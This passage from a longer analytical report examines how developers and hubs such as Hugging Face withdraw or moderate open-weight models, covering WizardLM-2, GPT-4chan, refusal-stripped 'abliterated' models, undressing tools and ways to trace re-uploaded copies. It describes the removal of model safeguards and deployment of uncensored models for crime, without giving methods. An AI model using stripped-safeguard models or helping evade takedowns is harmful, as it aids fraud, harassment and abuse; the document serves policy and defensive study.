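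Kim's figures come from hosted models and leave out applications that nobody repaired. But a program that downloads its model from a hub by name will fail in much the same way when the page is removed, while a program with its own saved copy will keep working. The sudden removal of the older models therefore hurt only the people who relied on the official page.

### Why a retraction is a request

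LLM Reference's catalogue entry *WizardLM Team* lists two versions of WizardLM-2, including the largest, under Apache 2.0, a common free-software licence. Apache 2.0 gives everyone who receives the files a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, change and redistribute them, and to charge for doing so, as long as they keep the licence and its notices with the files. Deleting the original page does not end that right, so the people who uploaded WizardLM-2 again could generally do so lawfully, as could OctoAI, and Microsoft could only ask them to stop.

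Galactica's Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, is also irrevocable but covers only non-commercial use. People may keep sharing the weights for free even if Meta deletes its page, but a company would need Meta's permission to sell access to the model. If WizardLM-2 had carried this licence, Microsoft would have had legal grounds to make a commercial host withdraw it, but not to stop a hobbyist from giving away copies.

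Some licences let the developer end a user's rights. The catalogue lists a third version of WizardLM-2 under Meta's Llama 2 licence, which Meta can terminate for a user who breaks its terms. A developer's change of mind is not a breach by the user, so even this licence would not support a general recall.

Microsoft might have argued that the files were never validly licensed because its researchers had no authority to publish them without the board's approval. A court might well have rejected that argument because downloaders could not have known about an internal rule. There is no sign that Microsoft tried it. Courts have yet to settle whether copyright protects weights. If it does not, the developer's position is even weaker, because nobody would need a licence to copy them.

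A developer could also add a recall clause to its licence, requiring users to delete the files on request. The clause would give the developer a legal claim against a company with a known address and assets to lose, but would achieve little against an anonymous account. Many programmers would also avoid a model whose licence could require them to stop using it.

### Later retractions

Microsoft withdrew part of another open model in 2025. VibeVoice-TTS turns written text into speech and can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. Microsoft released it on 25 August and withdrew it 11 days later, after finding people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's project page, *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft did not describe the misuse, but it warns elsewhere on the page that convincing synthetic speech can be used for impersonation,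 fraud and disinformation.

In the original text of the notice, which survives in a copy of the project's documentation, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". This describes a suspension, but no developer could meet that condition for a model people run on their own machines. In the later text, Microsoft states only that it has removed the code and does not mention bringing it back.

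Microsoft removed the code for VibeVoice-TTS but not all of the weights. The project page still links to a version with 1.5 billion weights, although the online demo is marked as disabled, and Microsoft still listed that version on Hugging Face in May 2026. Similarly, Microsoft had earlier released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produces text, and users supplied a substitute. Code is easier to replace than weights because a competent programmer can rewrite it from a published description, while retraining a model takes data and computing power.

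Google's partial withdrawal of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, was closer to the Galactica case. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her, with links to fake news articles. On 31 October Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended, but it kept the model available through its API, VentureBeat reported.

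Blackburn was not satisfied, and in a letter of 21 November she pointed out that developers had already built the weights into hundreds of applications that Google did not control (quoted in Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). She put Gemma's downloads at more than 200 million.

Blackburn was right about the copies. Google's measure made sense for the problem as Google described it, since casual users had reached Gemma through AI Studio. It helped Blackburn less, because an application built on Gemma could still repeat the falsehood about her to its users. She demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could do that only for the models it hosts.

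Blackburn also reported that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent allegations when asked the same question, and she took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent them. But Gemini may be better at facts than the much smaller Gemma models, or Google may filter its answers. If it does filter them, the comparison is of little use, because a filter on Google's computers does not protect someone running Gemma at home.

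The evidence for a retraction in 2026 is thinner. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026), Microsoft released Mage-Flow, an image generator with 4 billion weights, in July under the MIT licence, which is even more permissive than Apache 2.0. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a brief news digest item, then reported that the official pages for three versions had disappeared, while copies that other people had converted to different formats remained. It gave no reason. Microsoft's page for another version, *Mage-Flow-Base*, was still up on 28 July, a week after the company uploaded the files. Microsoft may have removed the pages because of a safety problem, a technical fault or a mistake in the upload, and users who had built on Mage-Flow had no way to tell which.

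### What a developer can still do

A developer should start with a public notice that names the affected files, describes the fault and tells people what to do with their copies. The WizardLM team explained why the model was gone, but its apology didn't ask anyone to stop using or sharing copies. OctoAI apparently never received such a request, though it might have ignored one. The best place for the notice is the original page, in place of the files, so that programmers whose software has just failed can see why.

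A notice can also draw attention to the model. The fewer facts it contains, the more people guess, as the Reddit users did about WizardLM-2. Microsoft had promised a test result within a short time. Publishing it would have ended the speculation if the result was good, or given hosts a reason to act if it was bad.

The developer can then publish a corrected version. If the developer replaces the files under the same name, programs that fetch the latest version will pick up the correction without code changes. This matters because Kim's results suggest that most programmers do nothing until something breaks. But a sudden change in the model's behavior can also break programs, so the developer should explain in the notice what has changed.

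In December 2025, Microsoft published something like a corrected version of VibeVoice. The new speech model was smaller and came with a fixed set of voices, supplied in a form meant to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Users who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team. Fraudsters who want to imitate a particular person's voice will keep using the August version, even if podcasters who need a narrator switch to the new one. Corrected versions work best for harms that users themselves want to avoid, such as Galactica's invented references.

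It is worth asking hosts to withdraw a model even when the licence gives the developer no right to insist. Evidence of a serious fault could persuade a company that sells access to the model, because it has a reputation to protect and customers who may ask about safety. The developer has to keep asking, because new hosts can appear at any time. The LLM Reference catalogue, last reviewed in October 2026, still lists API prices for two versions of WizardLM-2, starting at 5 cents per million input tokens. Some of its entries may be out of date, but they suggest that companies kept selling access to the model long after Microsoft deleted it. Hubs can also remove copies under their own rules without the uploader's consent.

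None of these measures gives the developer as much control as it had before release. In 2025 OpenAI delayed its first major open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that released weights "can't be pulled back", Gizmodo reported. Microsoft could have kept the untested WizardLM-2 offline with a simpler precaution, requiring the board's approval before the account that published its models could make files public. The researchers' lapse would then only have delayed the release.

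Meta opened Galactica's demo and published its weights together, and the public found the faults in less than three days. Meta could have avoided much of its trouble by opening the demo alone for a few weeks. It would then have known about the faults before deciding whether to publish the weights, in which sizes and with what warnings.

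## When a model hub gates or removes a model

Microsoft could delete WizardLM-2 from Hugging Face because the files were its own. More often, a hub has to decide whether to gate or remove a model that its uploader wants to keep online. Hugging Face had no content policy to guide it when it faced this decision in June 2022 over GPT-4chan, which wrote like the users of a notoriously hateful message board.

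### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model made by the research group EleutherAI. His training data was 3.3 million threads from 2016 to 2019 on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They contained more than 130 million posts, many of them racist, antisemitic or misogynist.

Kilcher then had nine bots post the model's output on the same board without telling its users. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), the bots posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours, which Kilcher said was more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. The total passed 30,000 within a few days. Users were confused at first, then concluded from the frequency of the posts that a bot was writing them.

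On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the experiment and put the weights on Hugging Face. As The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, recounts, he also released code for running the model on a server and a website where anyone could try it, but he kept the code for the bots to himself. Hugging Face closed access in three steps:

1. It switched off the widget on the model's page, a box in which visitors could try the model on Hugging Face's computers. Three days after the upload its chief executive, Clément Delangue, announced that the weights would stay up.
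2. It gated the model, using a feature that it had been developing and now rushed out.
3. It blocked all downloads but left the page up, with a notice that listed hate speech, spam and harassment as misuse.

Critics said the model had been downloaded over 1,000 times by around the time of Delangue's announcement, and The Gradient counted more than 1,400 downloads before the block. If both figures are right, several hundred downloads, perhaps a quarter of the total, happened while Hugging Face was deciding what to do.

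Several people had also put copies elsewhere. One user who wanted the model for research accepted the gate's conditions, but their program still could not fetch the files. Another user replied by offering copies.

### The argument over GPT-4chan

People argued about the model on social media and in KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the model's page. Kathryn Cramer, the graduate student who opened the thread, saw nothing wrong with training and testing such a model, but she objected to the 30,000 posts. She had tried the model four times with harmless opening sentences. One reply included a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

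Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, objected that anyone could download GPT-4chan. She wanted access controls like those medical researchers often place on sensitive data, which require applicants to register, describe their project and sign an agreement. One collection of hospital records also requires a course in research ethics.

Kilcher answered by asking for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. He added that most websites require a login, that 4chan itself had blocked him, and that it was hard to make the model generate text aimed at a particular person.

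He was right to ask what the model added to the tools people already had. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks begins with the same question, which it calls capability gain. But he asked for too much when he demanded proof of harm that had already happened. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Vice that people can object to someone throwing fuel over a prison wall without waiting for the fire. He also ignored the difference in effort. A capable programmer could have trained GPT-J on the same posts, but Kilcher's project took roughly three months, and downloading the result took one click.

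Delangue called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but still defended hosting the model. He said the page and the video carried clear warnings, the widget was off, and researchers could learn from a model trained on such data. One commenter replied that the widget had never been the main danger, because it produced one message at a time, while anyone with the weights could automate thousands, as Kilcher had just shown. That objection has held up, since switching off the widget keeps out casual visitors but doesn't prevent automated posting, the use that worried people most.

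Delangue and Kilcher also pointed out that GPT-4chan beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But the higher score is not good evidence that GPT-4chan was more truthful. The Gradient noted that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part because they had learned the misconceptions. Further training had probably made GPT-4chan lose some of them and answer more randomly, which raised its score. On the written part, an irrelevant answer counts as truthful. Kilcher later said he had meant to show that the test was flawed.

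The most useful suggestion came from commenters who asked Hugging Face to disable the model until the gate was ready. That would have been a suspension in the strict sense, with a clear condition for reopening. Hugging Face eventually blocked downloads, but only after the model had been downloaded several hundred times. Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, when gating was not yet available. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face employee, later wrote that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

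### From a warning label to a ban

By 2023 Hugging Face had a graded set of measures, most of which it listed in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. The table orders them by severity and adds the widget and the two harshest steps.

| Measure | What changes for a visitor | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | A pop-up appears, which the visitor can click through or turn off for good | The model's owner |
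| Lower visibility | The model drops out of trending lists and feeds | Hugging Face |
| Widget off | The visitor can't try the model on the page | Hugging Face or the owner |
| Gating | The visitor must accept conditions and share contact details before downloading | The owner, sometimes at Hugging Face's request |
| Made private | Only the owner and people the owner admits can see the page | The owner, sometimes at Hugging Face's request |
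| Downloads disabled | The page stays, but nobody can fetch the files | Hugging Face |
| Repository removed | The page disappears | Hugging Face or the owner |
| Account banned | The user can no longer publish on the hub | Hugging Face |

Several of Hugging Face's milder measures depend on the uploader. They work when a careful researcher has underestimated a risk, but badly when the uploader made the model in order to get rid of its safeguards.

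Oakden-Rayner wanted somebody to judge each application, but on Hugging Face the owner of a gated model receives applicants' contact details and decides whom to admit. Kilcher would therefore have judged the applications for GPT-4chan. Owners can also approve everyone automatically. The study *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which measures how well newer models withstand the removal of their refusals, gated five refusal-stripped models this way. Automatic approval keeps nobody out, but it gives the owner a list of accounts to warn if the model turns out to be worse than expected. Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that gating this way also puts the owner in a stronger legal position, because courts tend to enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept.

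Anyone can propose the "Not For All Audiences" label for a model on Hugging Face, but the model's owner decides whether to add it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, found the label on 1,916 of the 11,598 such models it identified there (16.5 per cent), and took this as the share that the hub had flagged for breaking its policy. Many of those labels may have come from the owners themselves, so the figure is a poor measure of how often Hugging Face intervened.

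Disabling downloads is more transparent than removing the page. Visitors to GPT-4chan's page could still read the notice and the discussion, which showed that the hub had acted and roughly why. When a whole page or account disappears, outsiders often can't tell who removed it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the security research company 10a Labs, reports that an account with 936 repackaged uncensored models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after early March 2026, but not whether the hub banned the account or its owner left.

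### A policy based on purpose

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, let it remove anything at its sole discretion. Gorwa and Veale trace how its rules then changed. In August 2022, two months after GPT-4chan, the company published a policy with rules for comments and discussions but none for models, on which it invited feedback. In June 2023 it dropped the distinction and listed what it would restrict in text, data and models alike. The list covers sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, anything that promotes weapons development, and content that tries to generate code for breaking into computers.

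Such a list is easier to apply to a picture than to a model. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but a model is also a tool, and Gorwa and Veale distinguish what its maker intended, what it could do and what people have done with it. Intention is the easiest to check because the maker often states it in the name or description. Moderators have to test a model to learn what it can do, and they need evidence from outside the hub to learn what people do with it.

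According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the current policy also requires uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse before publishing anything that could generate child abuse material or terrorist propaganda. Hugging Face can remove content, or suspend or close accounts, and users who disagree can complain by email.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that had been modified to remove its refusals. Fasano and colleagues had found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could build complete exploits, and the modified version's creator had marketed it for offensive cyber work. According to Stokel-Walker, the same creator's other modified version, also with refusals removed, was still on Hugging Face in November, behind a gate that asks users to accept conditions. The creator claims that this version refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful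 requests.

A policy based on purpose could explain that difference, since only one of the two models had a stated purpose, but it can't explain why other models advertised for offensive security also stayed up. The makers of one say they tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

The rule would mostly regulate advertising even if the company applied it consistently. Two models made from the same base, with their refusals removed in the same way, can give an attacker the same help under different descriptions. Removing the openly advertised one may still be worthwhile because it makes such models harder for beginners to find, but it does little to stop people who know what they are looking for.

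### How many refusal-stripped models there are

Estimates of the number on Hugging Face differ because each counts something else.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Models classed as uncensored, out of more than 700,000 language models | To early 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Models whose makers removed the safeguards | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
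| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of such models | The same | 8,164 |
| WYSU | Models listed as abliterated | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

The May figure comes from WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR. The report gives about 600 for 2024. Counts based on tags miss anything its uploader did not label. 10a Labs searched for keywords and had a language model sort the results, without checking a sample by hand, so its totals may be too high or too low.

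These estimates show the same trend. Tools that automatically remove refusals from models became popular in late 2025, and 10a Labs found that the number of newly altered models, not counting copies, rose from about 89 to about 338 a month.

A small team at a hub could review these uploads. They peaked in early 2026 at 1,077 a month in total, or about 35 a day, and most of the models in question carry labels that make them easy to find. Volume therefore does not explain the uneven enforcement very well. Moderators would also need a rule for what to do with each page, and "designed for cyberattacks" settles only the cases in which the designer states that purpose.

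### Tools that undress people

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small applications that let anyone use a model in a web browser. They run on Hugging Face's computers, so the company can shut one down completely, as a provider can with a hosted model.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined how far Hugging Face used that power against tools that make fake nude pictures of real people. They ran three tests:

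- They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent checked their output, and none checked what users asked for or uploaded.
- They took the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces and asked each, in one plain sentence, to undress a woman in an AI-generated photo. Seven did.
- They put up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded requests and always returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests.

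Of those requests, 73 per cent were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83 per cent were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95 per cent of those people were women. The researchers classed 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests, around 50, as targeting a minor. Few of the people shown were famous.

The 73 per cent is a share of requests and does not describe Hugging Face's users in general, and someone who kept getting an error may have tried several wordings. A language model classified the requests, although the researchers checked a sample. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the figure a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use, but it could also overstate the demand on tools that have filters. According to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Gemini and ChatGPT refuse this kind of request,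 so people who want such pictures have a reason to go to sites that don't. But that makes moderation more urgent on an unfiltered site.

Hugging Face's written policy already forbids sexual content made without consent and all sexual content involving minors. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers had adopted. It also said it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform, according to a 30 July letter by Senator Margaret Wood Hassan for the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. Hassan asked how many such tools the company had found and how many it had removed. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Childhood referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police service that takes reports of illegal content.

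Hugging Face could test its Spaces, though it may be right that it can't watch every request to all 1.5 million of them. In August AI Forensics built a prototype that does this. Because an explicit picture can be consensual, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) explains that a test also has to check whether the output still shows the person in the original photo. According to the project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the prototype found Spaces that could produce such images. Hugging Face could run such a test whenever someone publishes a Space or changes its code, which would be far less work than scanning every picture.

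Downloadable models of particular people are harder to deal with. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 of them, mostly on Civitai, a hub for image models. They had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. When Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025. That December, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* still found dozens of models there for making pornographic pictures of female celebrities, with file names that made their purpose clear. Hugging Face could have applied even its narrowest rule, the one about intention, to those models.

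### Politicians who may and may not sing

In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that could make the voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader, sing whatever a user chose. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site still hosted similar models of President Joe Biden's voice. A Hugging Face co-founder had justified one removal by saying that the underlying software's terms prohibited models made for "political purposes" and that the company's own terms prohibited impersonating people without their consent. The consent rule seems to protect Biden as much as Xi.

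404 Media published its findings weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site, and asked whether the company was treating Xi as a special case. This cannot be determined from the public record. Hugging Face publishes the removal requests it receives from governments and companies, ten of them by November 2023, but Gorwa and Veale found that it had redacted parts of the request about one Xi model and published no request for another. A simpler explanation is that somebody complained about Xi's models and nobody complained about Biden's. A hub that acts mainly on complaints will enforce its rules unevenly even if it has no political preference, and the people with the most persistent complainants will get the most protection.

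### The case for hosting such models

Researchers need altered models to study how safeguards fail. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with security research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US-government-supported counterterrorism research centre, said police might use such a model to simulate an attack. GPT-4chan could have helped people who build hate-speech detectors, although The Gradient noted that other researchers had trained similar models for that purpose without releasing them.

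In July 2026, hosted models refused to analyse an attack on Hugging Face's systems, and staff turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2, SiliconANGLE reported. The original model did the job without anyone having to remove its refusals first. The episode supports hosting open-weight models, but it doesn't show that a hub should host every altered version.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals from models, compares a model to a search engine and objects that a handful of companies decide which questions it may answer. He told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structures forever".

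Refusal-stripped models can encourage a user, which search results don't do, so the comparison with a search engine is incomplete. Hunter has watched such models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb, and he worries about the effect on someone with no other company. Weidmann's point about power is stronger, but it applies more to a ban on possessing these models than to a hub's decision to stop distributing them. People with the skill could still alter their own copies, and Weidmann is already preparing for hubs to drop these models.

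10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models and classed 25 per cent as openly malicious, meaning designed for things like fraud, hacking or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous, including general chatbots and tools for processing documents. The 25 per cent is only a rough guide, because the count misses private use and a language model did the sorting. Still, it suggests that removing every uncensored model would inconvenience many people who are doing nothing criminal, while leaving them all up would supply a substantial minority who use them for crime.

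*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* makes a present-day version of Kilcher's argument. The study altered ten base models and found that other people had already published versions of nine of them with refusals removed. It released its own versions of eight of those nine openly, arguing that comparable models were available, though it conceded that they might not be equally effective. It withheld the ninth because Google's terms for Gemma forbid circumventing its safety filters. It found no earlier public version of the tenth, so it used the gate with automatic approval.

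This reasoning is sound for any one upload but troubling when applied to all of them, because each new version adds to the evidence that such models are already available. The first one for any base model makes the next easier to justify. The study was right to treat the first one differently, but a gate that admits everyone offers little protection at the only point where a restriction could have made much difference.

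Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the groundwork for this way of removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about hosting the results. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can alter models themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everyone the finished product. The difference is largest when a newly released model is much more capable than earlier open-weight ones and nobody has yet published a stripped version. A hub could put stripped versions of such a model behind a gate that its own staff control, with a date for reviewing the restriction. For an old, small model with dozens of stripped versions in circulation, the same gate would mostly delay researchers.

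## Chasing copies after a removal

A model can return after a hub removes it, because anyone who has already fetched the files can publish them again.

### How a model outlives its page

| What survives | How it comes about | Who could still act |
|---|---|---|
| Files on private machines | Every completed download leaves a copy | The owner of the machine |
| Re-uploads | A downloader publishes the same files, often under another name | The site that hosts them |
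| Compressed versions | Someone shrinks the files so that they run on smaller machines | Each site that hosts one |
| Other derivatives | Someone trains the model further or merges it with another | Each site that hosts one |
| Paid services | A company runs its own copy and sells access | The company |
| Mirror sites | A site copies what a hub holds, often automatically | The mirror's operator, perhaps in another country |
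| File-sharing networks | Downloaders' own computers pass pieces of the file to one another | Each participant, separately |

Compressed versions also count as derivatives, as they do in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face. They have their own row because they behave almost like the original and are easier to run.

10a Labs found that people repackaged each refusal-stripped original on Hugging Face 2.4 times on average. Only 24 per cent of the accounts that stripped models also compressed them. One account's 192 stripped models led to about 1,800 compressed copies on other people's pages, more than nine each, and those copies would stay up if Hugging Face banned that account.

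Three accounts made 52 per cent of the 8,164 compressed copies, so 10a Labs sees compression as the bottleneck in the supply. But one of the three has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, and banning it would remove those too. Another is the account that disappeared in 2026, which had made only 936 of the copies, or 11 per cent. 10a Labs says that the account's files still exist elsewhere, but does not count them.

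Once a copy runs behind a paid service, the hub that hosted the model is no longer involved. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites reports that GPT-J, the base model of GPT-4chan, powered WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals advertised on underground forums. Software projects also get models from several places. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used refusal-stripped models. Of these, 43 per cent mentioned one other registry in their instructions and 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

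### The chance that no copy returns

Suppose that *n* people have downloaded a model before its removal, and that each has the same small chance *p* of publishing it again. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

GPT-4chan had about 1,400 downloads when Hugging Face blocked it. If each downloader has a 0.5 per cent chance of re-uploading the model, the average number of re-uploads is seven, and the chance that no copy returns is 0.995¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.09 per cent. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance that no copy returns is about 25 per cent, so a return is still three times as likely as not. Nobody has measured the re-upload rate, so these figures are illustrations.

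The next table also accounts for time, assuming a steady pace of roughly 14 downloads an hour. This rate comes from critics' count of 1,000 downloads in GPT-4chan's first three days.

| Hub blocks downloads after | Downloads by then | No copy returns, if *p* is 0.5% | No copy returns, if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14 | 93% | 99% |
| 6 hours | 84 | 66% | 92% |
| 1 day | 336 | 19% | 71% |
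| 3 days | 1,008 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 100 hours | 1,400 | 0.09% | 25% |

Each download reduces the chance by the same proportion, so the earliest downloads lower it by the most percentage points. With *p* at 0.5 per cent, every 138 downloads halve it. Waiting one day lowers it by 81 percentage points, and waiting three more days can lower it by no more than the remaining 19. A hub that is unsure about a new model therefore gains much more by blocking downloads while it decides than by making a good decision on the fourth day.

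For a popular model, the period in which removal is useful may be less than an hour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, had over 3 million downloads a month, or about 4,000 an hour. If the chance *p* that a download leads to a re-upload is 0.1 per cent, the chance that no copy returns would fall below 2 per cent within the first hour. The true chance is higher because some of those downloads are the same machine fetching the file again.

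### What the formula leaves out

Some copying is automatic. If a program mirrors every new release within minutes, a copy exists elsewhere once it has run, whether or not any person downloads the model. The busiest account that 10a Labs studied is partly automated and takes public requests, of which it has received about 3,000.

People also influence one another, which can raise or lower the chance that no copy returns. Suppose a model's downloaders are equally likely to be a group that cares about it, of whom 0.5 per cent would re-upload it, or a group that doesn't, of whom 0.01 per cent would. The chance that no copy returns is then the average of 0.09 per cent and 87 per cent, or about 44 per cent. Putting the average re-upload rate of 0.255 per cent into the formula gives only 3 per cent, because it ignores the chance that the downloaders share a lack of interest.

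A removal can also create interest in the model. If the news leads three times as many people to re-upload it, raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the chance that no copy returns falls from 25 to 1.5 per cent. Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM-2 had some of this effect.

Finally, each re-upload attracts new downloaders, some of whom may publish it again. With *p* at 0.5 per cent, a copy that gets 100 downloads before the hub removes it leads on average to half a new copy. The seven original re-uploads then lead to about 14 in total (7 ÷ 0.5) before the chain dies out. If each copy gets 300 downloads, it leads on average to 1.5 new ones and the number grows. To stop the spread, the hub has to remove each copy before its two-hundredth download.

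### Finding exact copies

A hub can recognise an unaltered copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents with a standard formula. Renaming the file doesn't change the hash, and two different files practically never share one.

The best-documented use of hashes to trace removed models followed Civitai's ban on models of real people in May 2025. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted anything, and hundreds of people used it to organise an archive. Some shared software for uploading models in batches. Researchers at the University of Zurich had been collecting data on the site. *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026), their study, covers more than 230,000 models and 40 million images.

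The researchers gave 404 Media a list of the deleted models with their names, old addresses and hashes. The reporter used it to identify the 5,000 re-uploads on Hugging Face, many of which had names such as "Test model" that didn't indicate their purpose. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, so about a tenth had reappeared on one hub within roughly two months. The true share is probably higher, because nobody searched everywhere.

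A hub could compare the hash of every new upload with a list of hashes of banned files and block exact copies before anyone downloads them. This would take little computing power, and it would have suited the Civitai models, which are small add-ons to image generators that don't need compressing. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so the check misses every compressed, merged or further-trained version. It also covers only the sites that share the list.

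### Recognising an altered copy

A developer can watermark a model before release to recognise models derived from it, but Casper and colleagues report that compression, further training, merging and pruning (cutting out some of the weights) can each make current watermarks undetectable. They also found no mention of any tracing method in the technical reports of 16 widely used open-weight models, though a developer might use one without saying so.

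Without a mark, an investigator has to infer a model's descent from the model itself. Several methods feed the same texts to two models and compare the patterns of numbers inside them. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found two faults in this approach. With only 200 texts, the usual similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, can reach 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. A corrected version lowers that to 0.001. The second fault, that separately trained models come to resemble one another, has no such remedy. Seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other on the corrected measure, although one published method treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated.

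Tang and colleagues compare how the patterns change from one layer of the model to the next. In their tests, this method distinguished related from unrelated models even after further training, compression, merging and deliberate disguise. Each model's fingerprint is under 0.3 megabytes, so fingerprints for all 2 million models on Hugging Face would fit on an ordinary disk. Calculating them would be harder than storing them, because somebody would have to run every model.

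A second method, in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), looks for inherited structure in the weights and needs no test texts. It distinguished descendants from models trained independently and from distilled models, which inherit none of the original's weights. The paper warns that a match does not prove origin or wrongdoing by itself, and recommends checking release records and having a person review the result.

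Both methods need the model's files, which a company that sells access can keep to itself. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that only sends questions to the suspect model and checks whether its choices among a fixed set of answers match the original's pattern. Such a test could show that a service is selling a removed model under a new name.

Tracing the ancestry of every model on a hub would take millions of comparisons, according to Casper and colleagues, and existing methods work poorly on merged models, which have several parents. A hub looking for versions of one removed model has an easier task, because it can compare each upload with that model alone, but false alarms are a problem. If a test wrongly matches one unrelated model in 1,000, scanning 2 million models would flag 2,000 unrelated ones, probably far more than the number of real copies. Staff would have to check those by hand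 or restrict the scan to models of a similar size and design.

Tse and colleagues also suggest indirect signals. A developer can watch how people misuse its comparable hosted models and infer what users of the downloaded ones may be doing. Developers and hubs can also warn one another about incidents. Such signals show what kinds of misuse occur but rarely where a file is.

### Notices and pressure

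A developer or campaigner who finds a copy can ask the host to remove it. In July 2025 Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of celebrities. Many of the models came from the Civitai archive. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some but not all of them. It had not banned the most prolific uploaders, and Transformer quickly found similar models on their pages.

A takedown notice covers one address, and the uploader can post the model at another within minutes. A few accounts had uploaded much of the archive, so closing them would probably have removed more copies than reporting any list of links. Whether a notice works also depends on the host's rules, because a model modified to stop refusing requests is usually legal, and the host may be in a country that doesn't require it to remove illegal files.

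Companies that serve a model are easier to pressure because they have names, customers and bank accounts. Civitai's ban on content depicting real people, which followed pressure from payment companies, removed at least 50,000 models from the site where most people looked for them. Civitai also cited new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Such pressure has little effect on someone who gives the files away, and a company that serves a lawful model under a free licence can refuse.

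### How much takedowns have achieved

Nobody has published a study comparing how many people use a language model before and after a hub removes it. Researchers have more carefully measured the effect of closing websites, and those studies are the best available guide to what a removal can do.

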